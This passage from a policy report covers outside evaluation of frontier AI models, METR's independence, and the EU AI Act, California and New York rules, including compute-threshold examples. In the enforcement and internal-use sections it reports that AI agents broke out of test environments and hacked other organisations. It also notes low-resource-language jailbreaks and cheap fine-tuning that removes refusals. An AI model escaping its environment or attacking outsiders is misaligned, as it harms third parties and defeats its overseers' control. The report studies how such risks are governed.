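OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

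### Whom the companies choose

The same few organisations appear in most of these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold the company to account. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free use of their models.

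Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR's disclosure of the November redactions shows that it will publish facts that are awkward for Anthropic, but not what it could do if Anthropic ignored a serious warning.

Researchers without connections find it harder to get special access. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants to its research programmes, while others might receive no answer. Nationality can also matter. In September, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a university in Nairobi or Toronto could not study what the model could do without its main safeguards. Work inside a company's offices also favours people who can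 move to San Francisco and sign a strict confidentiality agreement.

Leaving these people out makes the tests worse as well as less fair. Outsiders found after GPT-4's release that harmful requests in languages such as Zulu could get past its safeguards, one of the flaws that Longpre and colleagues list. A small group of specialists in biology and hacking might never have tested those languages. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. If outsiders could repeat an embedded team's tests on the public version of a model, they could check at least part of its work.

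Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation and standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient auditor. But if accreditation is expensive, the same few organisations will get most of the work. Safe harbours would help small groups and critics more, because they don't require a company to select anyone.

### What researchers can do with published weights

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do most of the white-box work that Casper and colleagues describe. They can fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and calculate attacks without asking the developer or signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish whatever they find, and others can repeat the work on the same version. METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025 without the company's involvement, whereas it studied GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their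 developers.

An auditor would still need the developer's cooperation to learn what it trained the model on, what it found in its own tests and why it decided to publish. Researchers also can't inspect the filters and monitoring on a developer's hosted service, and results from an open model may not apply to a closed one.

Outsiders also usually get the weights when everyone else does, which is too late to stop the release, though they can still warn users and influence the next model. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has more reason than other developers to invite testers before release, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling.

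## What the law requires of a release

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and which outsiders can test their models, but legislators have begun to turn some of these choices into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for releasing general-purpose models. American rules come mainly from a few states and cover fewer developers. These laws require developers to document their models, disclose certain information to the public and manage the risks of the strongest models, but they don't require permission to publish a model's weights.

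### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the developer that puts it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company puts a model on the market when it opens an API to Europeans or uploads the weights to a public site where they can download them, even free of charge. The site that stores the files is not the provider. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

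Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computing power its training used.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text of the main duties as amended up to July 2026. A provider must:

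- write technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a form that the Commission's AI Office provides.

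Only the summary has to be public. A journalist or a university can't demand to see the technical documentation, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and distribution methods, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations qualifies, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical,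 biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks.

A provider above the threshold may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but it can't use its safeguards as evidence. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, which continue to apply while it considers the argument. A developer that releases open weights therefore can't avoid the rules by citing refusals that users could remove.

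Most large developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures meet the same duties, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code.

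The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market at that point, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has since postponed some other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027. According to a European Commission press release, new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material were to apply from 2 December 2026.

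### What the open-source exemption lifts

A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid some of the duties, but only if the model has no systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model that qualifies for the exemption | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
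| A representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents and securing the model | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk still have the additional duties. The open-source exemption therefore helps developers of small and medium-sized models most, and does not help those who publish the weights of frontier models.

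To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement once a user passes a certain size. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 fail for that reason.

GLM-5.3's licence, which requires the largest hosts to pass a security review, is harder to judge. The guidelines allow safety terms that are proportionate and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria, but a review whose scope Z.ai alone decides would have trouble meeting that standard.

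The same allowance makes the EU more lenient than the Open Source AI Definition, which doesn't allow licences to ban particular uses. A responsible-use licence like BLOOM's could qualify for the EU exemption if its prohibitions were narrow enough. The exemption also doesn't require training code. A model can therefore be open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

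A developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, by offering the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, or by making people buy support they need to run it. It may still sell optional services alongside free weights. The Commission treats requiring users to provide personal data like payment, unless the data are used only for the model's security. The Swiss universities would therefore need a security reason for collecting Apertus users' email addresses if they wanted to rely on the exemption.

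One justification for the exemption is that published weights, together with information on architecture and use, ensure "high levels of transparency and openness". They do make the model's design transparent, but they reveal much less about how the developer made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published weights and still scored poorly for disclosure in 2025. The Commission concedes that an open licence may reveal little about training data, which is why it still requires the copyright policy and the public summary. But developers of exempt models do not have to document their tests for the authorities, and nobody can recover that information from the weights.

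### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

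Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access for evaluations, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond before being fined. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The AI Office used those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

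Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models were also asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Until then, most of these had been matters of company policy. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

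The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

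The AI Office is small for this work. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These should help because the Office can't inspect every provider, and many violations would be visible only from inside a company.

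### What the training summaries have achieved

The public summary is the only document that every provider must publish, including those with an open-source exemption. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only thin summaries or none by late August, and some of the Commission's first requests went to those that had not published the form.

The summaries that do exist are uneven. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books would learn little from OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists types of website instead of domain names. The Apertus summary is also vague about web crawling, but she could hire someone to reconstruct the training data for the first version of Apertus with the team's scripts and search it.

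California has a similar law, AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used to train generative AI. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might find a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is suing to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it for the company while the case continues, and xAI asked an appeals court in November to reverse that decision.

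Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that dataset transparency laws can't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. A list of sources doesn't show why a developer kept some pages and discarded others, and those choices can shape a model as much as the sources do. This is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but not to dismiss the summaries, because a copyright owner has to know that a company used a source before the reasons for using it matter.

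### American state laws and the White House Accord

Two state laws deal with the risks of frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord of September 2026 is an agreement between companies and President Trump and has no statutory basis.

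| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Binding and in force | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of frontier models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
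| Main demands | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | Published safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None set by law |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it secures its weights. It can write the framework largely as it likes but must follow it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. The law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so publishing weights requires the same disclosures as offering the model through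 an API.

SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei said, but only from the framework and the risk summaries. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

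For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of revenue, far below the EU's 3%. Bad publicity and the evidence that a false report would provide in a lawsuit may deter such a company more than the penalty would.

The federal government wants to replace state rules with a national policy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to prepare legislation that would override them. The order did not repeal any state law, which only Congress or a court could do, so it doesn't excuse developers from complying with SB 53.

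The Accord asks companies to hire an outside auditor, which neither state law requires. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that companies must do this a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditor could do the limited kind of check that Brundage and colleagues rate as level 1, or a much deeper one. Because the commitment is voluntary, a company would not break the law by choosing a lenient auditor.

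### Chinese open-weight models in American and Chinese law

In July 2026, when Kimi K3 drew attention to how nearly Chinese developers had caught up, officials in Washington discussed whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai and Moonshot have since published stronger models, and Americans still download, test and pay to use them, so the debate evidently did not lead to an immediate general ban.

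The effect of a ban on Chinese models would depend greatly on its form. The government could easily stop its own agencies from using them. A rule against hosting them would affect many businesses, because most can't run a model as large as K3 themselves. A ban on private downloads would be the hardest to enforce and would do the least to stop criminals, who could get the files abroad. Unlike the June export directive against Anthropic's hosted models, it also couldn't cut off anyone who already had the weights.

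China's rules focus more on public AI services than on the release of model weights. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to people in mainland China. Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they do not require a separate permit to publish weights. Moonshot must therefore comply with them for its Chinese chatbot, but people abroad can download a model without using any service the measures cover.

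The rules can still affect people outside China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer often uses one model for both its Chinese service and its worldwide release. This probably helps explain why DeepSeek's model avoids discussing Tiananmen Square even when someone runs it in Nairobi.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens and plans to publish the weights under the MIT licence. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process it and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

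6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters because it is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters every time. For a model that uses only some of them, the active number is the right one. If the model had 2.8 trillion parameters in total, as Kimi K3 does, using that number in the formula would give 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 28 times too high and would wrongly put the model above California's threshold.

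| Threshold | Operations | The model's total compared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 120 times as much | Covered |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 times as much | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 12% of it | Not covered |

The model's estimated training compute is 20% above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, but the developer must still act on its best estimate. It must also add the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data, including discarded data. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which it distilled this one.

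The MIT licence would satisfy the EU, but the presumption of systemic risk removes the exemption. In order, the developer has to:

- estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold;
- appoint a representative in the EU before the release, if it is based elsewhere;
- assess the systemic risks, test the model and reduce the risks, with the knowledge that users will have the weights;
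- prepare the technical documentation, the information for other businesses and the copyright policy;
- publish the summary of training content;
- keep the documents up to date after the release, continue to assess the risks and report serious incidents.

In California, SB 53 would require nothing for this model, although AB 2013 could still require a summary of the training data.

If the developer had stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The exemption would then apply unless later training took the model past the threshold or the Commission designated it, and the developer would need only the copyright policy and the public summary from the list. The two models might differ little in ability. Any fixed threshold can treat similar models differently in this way, and this one also covers more models every year as developers use more computing power.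 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

Outsiders can sometimes do the same calculation. Moonshot doesn't disclose how much data it used to train Kimi K3, but a model with 104 billion active parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on twice that many, so K3 is very probably above the threshold, whatever its licence.

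### Modified copies

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power. For the model in the example, that is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or training on almost 7 trillion additional tokens. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks that used up to 300 million tokens. An attack of that size on this model would take

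6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations,

about one 22,000th of the limit. A person could remove a model's refusals and publish the result without owing the Commission a single document. Other laws would still apply if the person helped with a crime.

The Commission admits that few modifications use enough computing power to reach the limit today. It set the limit high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, and a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records shouldn't need compliance staff to do so. But computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety, because removing safeguards takes so little of it.

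The original developer has to fill part of this gap. The guidelines shift responsibility for large modifications away from the first provider because it can't reasonably foresee their effects. That reasoning implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of refusals. If so, a developer that tests only the version it publishes would not have properly assessed the systemic risk. The duty seems to require the kind of evidence that OpenAI produced with its worst-case training of gpt-oss.

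After release, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which would remove it from official pages and hosted services in Europe, but neither the Commission nor the developer can do much about copies already downloaded. A later training run can add to the provider's duties, because the guidelines treat further development by the same company as part of the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so its new name would not restart the count of training compute.

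### Models that a company uses only internally

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's escapes, because they happened during tests. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

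Both readings have support. The exclusion is in the Act itself, which outweighs the Commission's guidelines. But the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks over the whole life of a model, which under the guidelines begins with the main training run. The guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product it sells. A model that writes most of a company's code might count as on the market, but one still in testing probably wouldn't. If the Commission brings a case, the courts may have to decide.

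SB 53 is clearer about internal use. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The public doesn't see these summaries, but at least one authority learns about a dangerous model before its release.

### Developers outside the jurisdiction

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so a Chinese company that offers its weights to Europeans has the same duties as a French one. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a business sells a product built on the model in Europe anyway, that business becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

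The Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a small foreign laboratory that publishes free weights than from a company with European customers. The company has sales to lose, and a representative in the EU gives the Commission someone to contact. The laboratory may have no customers or assets in the EU, and it doesn't need a representative if its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Commission could press European hosts to remove the files, but people could still download them from a server elsewhere.
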